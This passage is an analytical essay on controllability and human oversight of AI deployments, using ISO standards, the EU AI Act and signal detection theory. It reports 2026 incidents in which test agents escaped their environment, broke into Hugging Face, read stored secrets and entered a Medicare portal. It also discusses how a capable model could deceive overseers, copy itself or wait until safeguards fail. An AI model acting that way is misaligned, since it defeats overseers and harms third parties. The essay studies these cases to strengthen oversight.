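- *Model condition*: she has a model of how the system works, so she knows that an open flag holds back the money.
- *Observability condition*: she can find out what state the system is in, perhaps from a list of suspended payments.

Leveson blames many accidents on a wrong belief about the state of the system. A person or an automatic controller can have the right goal and be able to act, yet still cause an accident because of such a belief. The captain of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized in 1987, left the mooring because he thought the car deck doors were shut. The controller of the Mars Polar Lander, a space probe, shut down the descent engines because it had wrongly registered a landing.

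Delays matter too. A command may take time to arrive, a process may take time to respond, and a sensor may report only at intervals. People can therefore prevent a harm only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to act + time for the action to work < time until the harm

This inequality makes "in time" something an office can check. It also shows why a faster stop button may achieve little if the office takes a week to notice a problem.

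### Two standards

ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, defines controllability as the ability to avoid a specified harm through the timely reactions of the people involved, possibly with support from external measures. Engineers rate each hazardous situation from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult to control or uncontrollable). According to Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs*, a situation belongs in C2 if at least 90% of drivers or other people in traffic can usually avoid harm.

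Engineers combine the rating with the severity of the possible injuries and the probability of the situation to decide how rigorously they must develop a component. For a life-threatening hazard in a common situation, a rating of C3 requires the strictest of four levels, while C1 allows a level two steps lower. An engineer who overestimates what drivers can do will therefore build less protection into the car. A city could use the same approach by asking, for each fault in its software, what share of its caseworkers would prevent the loss in the time available.

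The definition is hard to apply to a vehicle that has no driver. Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, propose replacing the driver's reactions with the system's ability to fall back to a safe state and how well people outside the vehicle can anticipate what it will do. Three of them work for Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck. Their proposal keeps the useful part of the old definition, the probability of avoiding harm. But a truck could score well on their measure even if no one could stop it, so the measure would reflect the vehicle's safety more than human control.

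ISO/IEC's technical specification *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), which covers AI systems in general, defines controllability as the property that allows a controller to intervene in an AI system's functioning. This requires the system to show its state to the controller well enough for control to be possible, and to accept and carry out the controller's instructions. Neither requirement sets a time limit, though ISO/IEC recommend elsewhere that a handover of control take no more than a reasonable time.

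The controller can be an authorised human or "another external agent", which might be a second program, so an AI system can be controllable in this sense even if no human controls it. ISO/IEC call controllability a "technical prerequisite" of human oversight. That is about right, because the specification covers what the software must make possible but not whether staff have the time or permission to use the controls.

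### Meaningful human control

The phrase *meaningful human control* comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, according to *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems* (Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, 2024). Many people agreed that humans should keep such control, but not on what made it meaningful. In response, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two necessary conditions. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022) apply these conditions in *Meaningful human control* to "human-AI systems", meaning the people and the software together.

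The *tracking condition* requires the whole deployment to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare this with a thermometer, whose mercury should move with the temperature and stay still when only the humidity changes. In the benefits office, a decision should depend on the applicant's income, but not on the day or time it is made. An office that counts a loan from the applicant's sister as wages fails to track the reason for having an income limit.

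The *tracing condition* requires that at least one person who designs or interacts with the system has a proper moral and technical understanding of it, and that the system's behaviour and effects can be traced to that understanding. The condition is fairly weak, because that person could be an engineer at the provider who has never met a caseworker.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues then propose four properties that designers can work on:

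1. The people and software have an explicit *moral operational design domain*, the range of situations in which they can and ought to operate. A hammer can injure someone, but it ought to hit only nails.
2. People and AI agents have compatible pictures of the task and of each other. A car becomes dangerous if its driver thinks the software is steering while the software has handed control to the driver.
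3. A person's responsibility does not exceed her authority, and her authority does not exceed her ability.
4. Each action of the AI agent has an explicit link, for instance in a log, to the decisions of people who know that they are morally responsible. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this may demand more than the original tracing condition.

The third property is the easiest to check. An organisation can list what it holds a caseworker responsible for, what she is allowed to change, and what she has the skill, time and information to change. If the first list is longer than the last, the job is badly designed. The first property is much harder to establish, because people disagree about morals, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues expect the boundaries of the domain to remain blurred. They found the four properties by brainstorming across disciplines and illustrated them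 with two scenarios, automated driving and AI-based hiring, so the properties are a reasonable proposal that still needs testing.

### Conditions for effective oversight

While those properties concern the whole arrangement, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask what one overseer needs. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she has four things:

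- *Causal power*: she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- *Epistemic access*: she knows enough about her situation, including the risk and how to reduce it.
- *Self-control*: she can choose any course of action open to her and follow through with it.
- *Fitting intentions*: she wants what someone in her role should want.

All four come in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the context. A factory robot may need a stop button, while software that ranks university applications might only need to let the overseer disregard the ranking and report problems to the provider.

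The list is close to Leveson's. Causal power corresponds to her action condition, epistemic access covers her model and observability conditions, and fitting intentions match her goal condition. The list adds self-control, which matters because people, unlike thermostats, get tired and bored. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who oversees a fleet of self-driving vehicles. If the job is so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders, her oversight is ineffective even though she has all the controls she needs.

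They also claim that the first three conditions amount to moral responsibility, so that effectiveness is moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. This definition works for one person, but in an office the conditions are often spread over several people. A clerk may notice that the software is suspending the wrong payments but lack permission to stop it, while a technician who has permission never sees the payments. Neither is an effective overseer by this definition. Together they can control the software if the clerk can reach the technician quickly and the technician believes her. Controllability is then an emergent property, because it depends on communication and trust between the two people as well as on what each can do alone.

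Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers some of the same ground for high-risk AI systems. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. They must either build the means of oversight into the system or identify measures for the deployer to take. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, an overseer must be able to

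- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it;
- remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output more than its reliability warrants;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The last two points give her causal power, and most of the rest gives her epistemic access. Article 14 covers little about self-control beyond the warning about automation bias, and it doesn't directly address intentions. That is understandable, because a software company can't determine what the city's caseworkers want. Article 26 requires the deployer to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Read generously, "support" could include their workload and how managers treat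 them.

Interface designers can somewhat influence overseers' intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) builds on the conditions of Sterz and colleagues, using co-design workshops and research on what makes jobs motivating. It suggests that satisfying work makes appropriate intentions more likely, but notes that designers may be unable to stop someone with bad intentions.

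### What controllability is not

AI safety researchers call a model *corrigible* if it accepts correction or shutdown without resisting. Corrigibility is a property of the model, and it does not make a deployment controllable if nobody knows what to correct. It can even reduce control, because a model that takes instructions from anyone will also take them from a fraudster who types them into the application form. This is why it matters that ISO/IEC specifies an *authorised* human controller.

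A person can be in the loop without having control. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe a manager who has the final say on whom to hire but merely signs off on the software's recommendations. She has the authority to decide, but she can't use it well because she doesn't assess the candidates herself. People can also control a deployment without approving each decision. Sterz and colleagues count reversing faulty decisions and adjusting the system's settings as forms of oversight. An office that pays straightforward claims automatically, checks a sample every day and corrects errors within the week may have better control over its system than one where a caseworker clicks "confirm" 300 times a day.

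A less autonomous system can be harder for people to control than a more autonomous one. Flemisch and colleagues describe an "unsafe valley" between two levels of driving automation. At the lower level, the car steers and brakes, but the driver must watch the road constantly. At the higher level, the car handles more by itself, and the driver may look away until it signals that it needs help. The less autonomous car can be harder to control because the driver must stay attentive with little to do. Speed also affects control. Flemisch and colleagues attribute part of the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 to trading programs that acted faster than people could manage. ISO/IEC consider controllability important at every level of automation.

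Legal responsibility does not show who has control either. A law can make a city liable for a software fault that the city could neither see nor repair. Such a law may be sensible, since it ensures that victims get compensation and gives the city a reason to choose its suppliers carefully, but it gives the city no control when the fault occurs. Sterz and colleagues warn that their account of moral responsibility is not a blueprint for legal responsibility, which varies between countries and areas of law.

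### Three test cases

*Late alerts.* Even if a model does whatever its overseer tells it, she can't correct its mistakes promptly if she sees its alerts a day late. Suppose the software wrongly suspends a tenant's payment 16 hours before the rent is due. The alert takes 24 hours, checking takes 2 and the bank needs 4, so the money arrives after 30 hours, 14 hours too late. With an immediate alert, it would have arrived after 6 hours. The delay would do no harm if the rent were due in three days. It matters much more if the fault is widespread, because software that wrongly suspends 40 payments an hour will have suspended 960 before the overseer sees the first alert.

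A model might resist correction but run on a machine with no network connection, where an operator can cut the power. The operator can prevent any harm that would end when the machine stops, as long as she knows when to cut the power, but she can't make the model do useful work that it resists doing. The model can also still affect the world through people who read its output and act on it, and it might persuade the operator not to cut the power.

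Suppose a caseworker may override any flag, but each override requires a written report and counts against her in her annual review. She recognises a wrong flag and lets it stand. Sterz and colleagues distinguish *pseudo-options*, which make no real difference, from options that are real but unattractive. Overriding is a real option here, so she has causal power. The penalty affects her intentions instead, as Sterz and colleagues expect when an overseer must file a report and thinks she could not justify the override. If her manager quietly reversed every override, overriding would become a pseudo-option.

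| Account of control | Late alerts | Resistant model | Penalised caseworker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control theory | Met, since finite time is enough | Not met, since she can only stop the model | Met |
| ISO 26262, adapted | Not met if the harm comes sooner | Met for harms that stop with the machine | Met, since she is able to act |
| ISO/IEC | Unclear, since there is no time limit | Met for stopping | Met |
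| Leveson | Observability comes too late | Met for stopping | Her goal has changed |
| Sterz and colleagues | No epistemic access in time | Met if she knows when to stop it | Intentions do not fit her role |

The standard for cars can leave out motives because a driver usually wants to avoid a crash at least as much as anyone else does. But the caseworker doesn't lose her home if a tenant's payment fails to arrive. In offices like hers, a definition that covers only what people are able to do will count a deployment as controllable even if nobody in it will act.

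The penalty in the third office is a rule of the office, so it is one of the institutions inside the deployment, and a judgement about the whole deployment should take it into account. If we considered only the caseworker, we could fairly call the office controllable but not controlled. The manager can still control the deployment, because the manager could abolish the penalty tomorrow. A claim about controllability should therefore specify who can change what, how soon, and under which rules.

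### Whose control?

Different people control different parts of the benefits office. A caseworker can change one decision in minutes, and the manager can change the cut-off in days. A regulator may be able to forbid the software altogether, though that could take months or years. An applicant can influence only her own case, by sending a document or appealing. Kudina and van de Poel link contestability to people's right to control what happens to them, and on that view appeals give applicants control as well as a remedy for unfairness.

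More control for one of these people can mean less for another. If the manager disables the override button so that every flag leads to an investigation, the office follows her instructions more exactly, but her caseworkers can no longer stop a bad investigation. Saying that this increases or reduces "human control" without specifying whose would be misleading.

Effective control can also serve bad ends. Flemisch and colleagues contrast a drug dealer who effectively controls his attack dog with a police officer who has a well-trained police dog. They consider only the officer's control meaningful, because they take social and ethical aims into account as well as obedience. The same distinction applies to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority was carrying out a policy, so giving it a better way to stop the system would not have helped the families.

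The tracking condition does not settle such conflicts, because it requires a deployment to respond to the relevant moral reasons but does not rank them. In the hiring example of Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, the employer may want more applicants and less discrimination, while the applicants may want a say in how they present themselves. They recommend including these groups when defining the moral domain and communicating the result carefully. This is good advice for the design stage, but the office still needs a rule for when two people give opposite orders.

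A common rule makes stopping easier than restarting. For example, any caseworker could suspend the model's flags, but only the manager and the ombudsman together could restore them. Such a rule makes sense if stopping does little harm, which in the benefits office depends on what stops. Applicants may wait a few days longer if caseworkers go back to reading files without flags, but thousands of tenants miss their rent if the payment program stops too. ISO/IEC define a *safe state* as one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. Hardly any state of a benefits office meets that definition, so the city has to choose the least harmful one in advance, probably one in which payments continue while the flags are off.

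### When the model is very capable

Someone worried about advanced AI might object that these conditions matter much less once a model is very capable. Such a model could hide what it is doing, mislead the overseer about the effects of her actions, persuade her that nothing is wrong, or copy itself to another machine before she reaches the switch. Each of Leveson's conditions would then hold only because the model allowed it to. On this view, whether people are in control depends on the model's disposition, which is a property of the model.

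Horses illustrate both the objection and the usual reply. Flemisch and colleagues point out that people ride horses and not tigers, and that even zebras are much harder to tame. No bridle makes up for the temperament of a tiger. But people also needed bits, reins, training and a long history of practical skill to control horses, and a gentle horse with a rider who can't see the road may still walk into a ditch. The reply to the objection is that a model's disposition is one condition among several. The late alerts show that a perfectly willing model can be out of control, and ISO/IEC list several reasons why a system might stop carrying out instructions, including lost communication and limited resources. (The list also contains "system defection", though this may mean no more than a defect.)

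The reply shows that a good disposition is not sufficient, but it does not show that the conditions are independent, so the objection is partly right. Suppose an office has three safeguards, each of which fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a thousand. But a capable model trying to get past them could wait until all three were down, or disable one while nobody was watching the others, and the one-in-a-thousand figure would no longer hold. With a weak model, an office can treat the model's disposition as one condition among several. The more capable the model and the more access it has, the more the other conditions depend on its disposition.

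People also shape a model's disposition when the provider trains it, but the city that uses the model can neither train it nor easily inspect it. The city is therefore assuming that the model will accept correction, just as it assumes that the provider's test data resemble the city's applicants. It can ask the provider for evidence, and it can limit how much depends on this assumption, for example by giving the model no way to change the alerts that the overseer relies on.

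## Evidence on whether people control deployed systems

An office can let a caseworker override a model without knowing whether she does so in the right cases or in time. Researchers have mostly studied whether people override the right cases, using experiments in which people accept or reject a model's recommendations. Evidence on whether people act in time comes largely from accidents, including two unusually well-documented incidents in the summer of 2026.

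### Professionals and a discriminatory model

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, tested whether professionals would correct a model that discriminates (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). First, 528 members of the public in Germany and Italy played the applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes to simulate doing a job, and decided how much borrowed money to return to simulate repaying a loan.

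The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and they strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

In one experiment, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between two applicants 12 times, and earned more if their applicants did well. About a third chose without a model, a third saw grades from a fair model and a third saw grades from a generic model. The software showed how each characteristic affected the grade. The researchers also told people that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate.

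The warning did not change how often people followed the advice. Even when a model graded one applicant clearly higher, people chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, whichever model they had. Without a model, they had tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair model and became a preference for men with the generic model. The fair model did not remove the bias between nationalities.

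Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that their participants showed *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The discriminatory model still changed whom they chose. They overrode it often, but not selectively enough to cancel its bias toward men. Most would have earned significantly more by following either model every time.

The study shows that human review left discrimination in place, even though the reviewers were professionals who knew about the problem. The EU Policy Lab (2025), which summarised the study for policymakers, suggests that human oversight may even perpetuate discrimination. The experiment can't quite show that, because it had no group in which the generic model's choices stood without human review. A model that strongly favours men would probably have discriminated more if nobody had overridden it.

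The participants' pay may have discouraged fair decisions. In validation, the generic models were correct about 91% of the time and the fair ones about 85%, so participants who wanted the money had a reason to prefer the discriminatory advice. (The researchers did not check these figures on separate test data.) Real employers can create the same conflict. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants described their role as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines.

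Unlike staff in a real office, participants in the experiment also had no colleagues to consult, no applicants to phone and no reason to expect an appeal. Most payments to the professionals were only a few euros, and an arithmetic test is a poor substitute for a career. These differences could have shifted the result in either direction.

### Green's review

Green reviews the wider evidence in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He concludes that the vast majority of studies suggest people cannot reliably protect others from an algorithm's errors, biases and inflexibility. He argues that policies that assume they can create a false sense of security and make vendors and policymakers less accountable for harm.

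*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment in which Green and Chen gave people pretrial case files, some with a risk score. People anchored on the score, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in their decisions.

Green's review is good evidence against assuming that oversight works. It doesn't show that oversight never helps, and it predates the published results of the Colorado trial, where social workers who were given a score seem to have protected children better. Sterz and colleagues describe the research as mixed. Green's claim about false security is plausible but harder to test, because that would require knowing which algorithms governments would have rejected if they couldn't have promised a human check.

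Looking only for automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations, may also be a mistake. *AI, Meet Human* (2024), a survey of research on people who make decisions with machines, reports that this bias is particularly strong in tasks that concern fairness to other people. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study had the opposite tendency and still did not prevent discrimination. Measuring how often people override a model is therefore of little use without also checking which recommendations they override.

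### Hits and false alarms

*Signal detection theory*, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise, separates the two. An overseer's *hit rate* is the share of wrong recommendations on which she intervenes, and her *false-alarm rate* is the same share for correct recommendations. Langer, Baum and Schlicker applied the theory to human oversight of inaccurate and unfair outputs in a 2024 paper, which *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) cites.

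Suppose the model in the benefits office makes 10,000 recommendations and 1% of them are wrong. The caseworker has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, so she intervenes on 80 of the 100 wrong recommendations and 990 of the 9,900 correct ones. Only 80 of her 1,070 interventions, about 7%, are justified.

In general, if *e* is the model's error rate, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the justified share is

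*e* × *h* / (*e* × *h* + (1 − *e*) × *f*)

When errors are rare, correct recommendations far outnumber wrong ones, so a caseworker with a high hit rate and a small false-alarm rate can still intervene more often on correct recommendations than on wrong ones. If the model made more errors, a much larger share of the same caseworker's interventions would be justified.

| Model's error rate | Errors she catches, per 10,000 cases | Correct recommendations she overrides | Share of interventions that are justified | Errors left if every intervention reverses the recommendation |
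|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 of 100 | 990 | 7% | 1,010 |
| 5% | 400 of 500 | 950 | 30% | 1,050 |
| 20% | 1,600 of 2,000 | 800 | 67% | 1,200 |

An overseer who simply reverses the outputs she distrusts raises the number of errors from 100 to 1,010 with the most accurate model, but lowers it from 2,000 to 1,200 with the least accurate. If an office improves its model while the same overseer keeps the same habits, her review can therefore go from reducing errors to adding them.

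The effect of an intervention depends largely on what the caseworker does. If she phones the applicant and always learns the truth, she corrects 80 errors and creates none, but makes 990 unnecessary calls. The arithmetic is a reason against quickly reversing an accurate model's decisions, but not against checking them.

The overseer could also become more cautious. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies language models as overseers, uses two standard terms to describe such changes. *Sensitivity* is how well an overseer can tell flawed recommendations from sound ones, and the *criterion* is how much evidence of a problem she requires before rejecting a recommendation. A change in accuracy can come from either, and the two call for different remedies. Better information can raise sensitivity, while a manager can shift the criterion just by penalising overrides.

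In the usual mathematical version of the theory, each recommendation seems more or less suspicious to the overseer, and these impressions follow two bell curves of equal width, one for sound recommendations and one for flawed ones. If the caseworker keeps the same sensitivity and can only reverse recommendations, her best criterion at a 1% error rate is very strict. She would catch 13 or 14 of the 100 errors and wrongly reverse about 6 sound recommendations, leaving about 93 errors in total. To do much better, she needs information that separates sound from flawed recommendations more clearly, such as the applicant's bank statement.

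These rates can be calculated only if someone can tell which recommendations were wrong. That is easy enough for a missed payslip, but *Automation Bias in the AI Act* points out that it may not be for a claim of discrimination. An overseer in hiring may have to apply anti-discrimination law, which depends on context and judicial intuition, rather than the statistical measure the provider chose. If a provider and a court would disagree about whether a recommendation was fair, they would also disagree about whether overriding it was a hit or a false alarm.

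### How much the recommendation leaves open

Douer and Meyer measure something else in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018). They treat the person and the machine as parts of one system that exchange information, and ask how much of the outcome the person contributes. In the simplest case, with a recommendation *R* and a final action *Z*, the measure is

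H(*Z* | *R*) / H(*Z*)

H is *entropy*, the standard measure of uncertainty. For an action with possible outcomes *z*, it is −Σ P(*z*) log₂ P(*z*), in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. H(*Z*) is the uncertainty about the final action before the recommendation is known, and H(*Z* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains once it is known. The ratio is the share of uncertainty that remains. It is 0 if the caseworker always follows the model and 1 if knowing the recommendation doesn't help predict her action.

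Suppose the model flags half of all applications, and the caseworker follows it 95% of the time whether or not there is a flag. She then refuses half of the applicants, so H(*Z*) is 1 bit. The remaining uncertainty is

−0.95 × log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 × log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29

so the ratio is about 29%. If she follows 99% of recommendations, it falls to about 8%. An office can calculate this from its log of flags and decisions without knowing who really qualified, which is a considerable advantage over hit rates.

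The drawback is that random overrides score as well as correct ones. Suppose the model is wrong in 5% of flagged and 5% of unflagged cases. One caseworker overrides the model in exactly those cases, so none of 10,000 decisions is wrong. Another overrides it in a random 5% of cases. On average she corrects 25 of the 500 errors and reverses 475 correct recommendations, which leaves 950 wrong decisions, but both caseworkers score 29%.

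The Joint Research Centre's study shows that this is a practical problem. Someone who follows a model's recommendation 55% of the time, whichever option it recommends, would score 99% on this measure, or almost complete control. Yet people who behaved roughly like this let a discriminatory model change whom they hired.

A low score can mislead too. A caseworker may read every file closely, agree with an accurate model 99% of the time and be ready to stop it if it goes wrong, yet score 8%, the same as a colleague who approves nearly everything unread. The ratio measures how much a person influenced the cases she saw, whereas controllability also includes what she could have done about cases that never arose. The ratio works best as a warning sign. A value near zero should lead an office to test its overseers with a few known errors, which would show whether they are reviewing cases carefully.

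### Approving what an agent does

An AI agent may take hundreds of actions in the time a caseworker needs for one file. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes three roles for a person. Someone *in the loop* approves each action, someone *on the loop* monitors the agent and steps in on exceptions, and someone *over the loop* sets objectives and reviews overall performance. But the paper also notes that all three were designed for models whose output goes to a person, and that monitoring an agent requires a signal that distinguishes bad actions from merely unusual ones.

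Suppose an agent proposes 500 actions, 5 of them harmful, and a person must approve each one. Like the caseworker, she has an 80% chance of stopping each harmful action and a 10% chance of stopping each harmless one. She will stop about 50 harmless actions. If her chances of noticing each harmful action are independent, she will stop all five only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), which is poor protection if each one does separate damage, such as deleting a different file.

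If the damage requires all five steps in sequence, she would almost certainly block at least one (1 − 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.9997). Requiring her approval for each action would then be an excellent safeguard, but only if each step looks suspicious, and in a long plan most may not. OpenAI concludes in its August 2026 technical report on the intrusion described below that agents can combine weaknesses in ways that may not be apparent when someone assesses each one separately. A person who approves actions one at a time has the same difficulty as an auditor who tests components one at a time.

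### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident is a rare opportunity to examine an organisation's control over time, specifically how long it took to *notice* that something was wrong, *attribute* it to the system responsible, and *stop* it.

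OpenAI had earlier chances to act. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research environment. Responders traced it to a cyber evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop. On 5 July, after another alert, responders found that agents had taken over an internal software service. They took the service offline, OpenAI rebuilt it, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. The people leading the incident response did not yet know how significant it was that the agents had been messaging each other.

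The agents first obtained confidential data from Hugging Face early on Saturday 11 July, and the intrusion continued until 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but the company did not know which model the system used. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

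On 19 July at 12:03 UTC, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about activity on its own systems. At first, the activity had no apparent connection with Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37, five and a half hours later. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as access credentials. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, contacted the company and concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. It disclosed this publicly the next day.

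The response came too late to prevent any of the intrusion at Hugging Face, which had ended six days before the alert. Runs were first stopped five and a half hours after the alert, which may be quick for a Sunday. By 23 July, OpenAI had reports that it had shut down everything using that family of models, but it found and shut down one more version on 29 July.

Hugging Face could defend itself without knowing whose agents were attacking it. By Thursday 16 July it had closed the way in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials. It is less clear how quickly it noticed the intrusion. Hugging Face wrote that Thursday that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, relaying the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. If the attack ended on Monday 13 July, as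 in OpenAI's chronology, that would place detection on Saturday 11 July, which conflicts with Hugging Face's account. Hugging Face took somewhere between hours and a few days to notice.

Control was thus split between the two companies. Hugging Face could remove the agents from its own systems but could not switch them off. OpenAI, which could switch them off, did not know for over a week that they had attacked anyone.

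Most of the dates for OpenAI's response come from OpenAI. The company commissioned a review from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, but asked them to cover only events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The decision on 27 June and the response from 19 July fall outside that period.

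### The Medicare portal

A few weeks earlier, another OpenAI agent, assigned to research medical spending, had entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public data early on 19 June, Australian time (18 June UTC), according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament.

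Nobody seems to have noticed at the time. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident internally by 12 August, after reviewing its agents' past runs. It waited until 10 September to email Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for public tip-offs. The agency's staff saw the email about 36 hours later, confirmed the weakness, and took the portal offline on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident on 19 September.

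| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents first obtain non-public data | 11 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI connects its agents with the access | 20 July, after 9 days | By 12 August, after up to 54 days |
| OpenAI informs the organisation affected | 20 July | 10 September, after 83 days |
| The organisation affected closes the way in | By 16 July, within 5 days | 15 September, after 88 days |

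The longest avoidable delay in the Medicare case was the period of at least 29 days between OpenAI's own record of the incident and its email. Better monitoring would not have shortened that delay. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the response was "not good enough" and that the company had learned to inform people even when it has only partial information (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026).

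The harm appears to have been small. OpenAI said in an email that it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or kept its access, and a government briefing classed the incident as "low impact". But the agency would have been just as slow to find out if the agent had done something worse.

Two incidents can't establish how quickly AI companies usually respond. They became public because controls had failed, and the calculation leaves out incidents that nobody has noticed yet, whose detection times are still growing. Both involved research models without the safeguards of OpenAI's products. In later tests, OpenAI found that adding the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold. This suggests that the incidents are poor evidence of what ChatGPT would do, though they are reasonable evidence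 of how OpenAI oversaw its internal tests.

### Which remedies have evidence

Sterz and colleagues report inconsistent evidence for *training* overseers and for showing them how confident a model is. The warning in the Joint Research Centre's experiment was a very short form of training, and it didn't make people more selective. The participants asked for guidance on when to override and for feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. Both requests are sensible, since people can't improve their hit rate without learning which cases they got wrong, but the study tested neither.

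Sterz and colleagues cite research in which decisions on certain tasks became more accurate when a system narrowed the options to a small set and a person made the final choice. This approach would suit a doctor choosing among diagnoses better than a caseworker who can only grant or refuse an application.

The best argument about *workload* is arithmetic. If each of the caseworker's 1,070 interventions is a 15-minute phone call, she needs about 268 hours for every 10,000 applications. If her manager allows 100 hours, she can make 400 calls and will find about 30 errors instead of 80, unless she can tell which cases are most suspicious. The Joint Research Centre's experiment did not address how much a lighter workload would also improve an overseer's judgement.

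A second reviewer can reduce false alarms or missed errors, depending on the rule for overriding the model. Suppose two caseworkers have the same rates and make independent mistakes. If both must agree to override, they catch 64 of the 100 errors and override 99 correct recommendations instead of 990. If either may override alone, they catch 96 errors but override 1,881 correct recommendations. Requiring agreement suits refusals of benefit, where a wrong override hurts someone, while letting either override alone suits a pause for checking, where a wrong override does little harm.

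The weak assumption is that reviewers make errors independently. Two caseworkers who have the same training and see the same screen will often miss the same errors, and a reviewer who sees her colleague's decision may agree with it for that reason alone. *AI, Meet Human* also reports that overseers often have little agreement on the correct answer. When two of them disagree, the office learns that the case is hard but not who is right. The results from teams of social workers in Colorado are encouraging, but that trial did not compare teams with individuals.

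A case history supports *authority to stop*, but no experiment does. OpenAI plans to define who may pause or end a run after signs of misbehaviour, and which behaviour staff must report and to whom. It is also building tools to halt evaluations across the company, and to end them automatically if the people it alerts don't respond quickly. The automatic stop would not have changed the outcome on 27 June, because staff responded and decided to let the run continue.

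A different criterion might have changed that decision. The caseworker's 1,070 interventions include about 12 false alarms for every real error caught, so intervening is worthwhile if an error does more than 12 times as much harm as an unnecessary intervention. Pausing a test run wastes some computing time and delays some research, while an intrusion into another company's systems does far more harm. An organisation in that position should stop on weak evidence and accept that most of its stops will be unnecessary. A benefits office should demand stronger evidence if intervening would mean suspending payments to thousands of tenants.

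OpenAI also expects better monitoring to help. It claims that its current system, which reads the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This may be true, but OpenAI made that assessment afterward, when it knew what to look for. The 27 June alert came two weeks before the break-in, so another alert would have helped only if the person who received it had decided to stop the run.

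## Measuring a property of a whole deployment

A regulator checking whether the benefits office is fair will eventually ask for a figure. The office could supply dozens, but most would describe the model, because models are easy to measure. To defend a figure about the whole deployment, the office has to show that the figure measures fairness rather than something easier to count, and that its study could have detected unfairness if there was any.

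### From a concept to a number

Social scientists have long had to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as ideology or democracy. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, recommend their methods for evaluating generative AI. The methods distinguish four levels, which also apply to a benefits office:

1. The *background concept* is everything people mean by a word. For fairness in a benefits office, this might include equal treatment, prompt payment and a hearing.
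2. The *systematized concept* is the explicit definition that someone chooses from all this, for example "a qualified applicant's risk of a wrong flag does not depend on where she was born".
3. The *measurement instruments* are the procedures for applying the definition: how the office samples applications, decides who qualified, records country of birth and calculates the rates.
4. The *measurements* are the resulting numbers, such as 6% in both groups.

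Wallach and colleagues think that machine learning researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instruments. Anyone who wants to dispute the definition then has to work it out from code or scoring rules. If the city writes its definition down separately, a tenant or an ombudsman can dispute it without knowing any statistics.

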